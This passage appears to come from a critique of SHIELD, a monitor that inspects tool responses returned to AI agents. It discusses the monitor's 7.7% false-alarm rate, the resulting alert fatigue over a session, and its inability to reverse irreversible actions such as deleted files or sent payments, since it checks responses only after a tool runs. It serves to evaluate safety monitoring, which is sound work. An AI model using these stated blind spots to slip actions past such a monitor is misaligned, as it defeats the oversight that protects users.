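SHIELD also flagged an average of 7.7% of honest responses. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider this rate low, but false alarms accumulate over a session. If they were independent, a session with 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. That could cause the same alert fatigue as too many approval prompts.

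All the tasks in the benchmark retrieve information, and none involves an irreversible action such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A monitor like SHIELD would be less useful for such actions because it examines a tool's response after the tool has run. It could hide a false answer from the agent but could not restore a deleted file.
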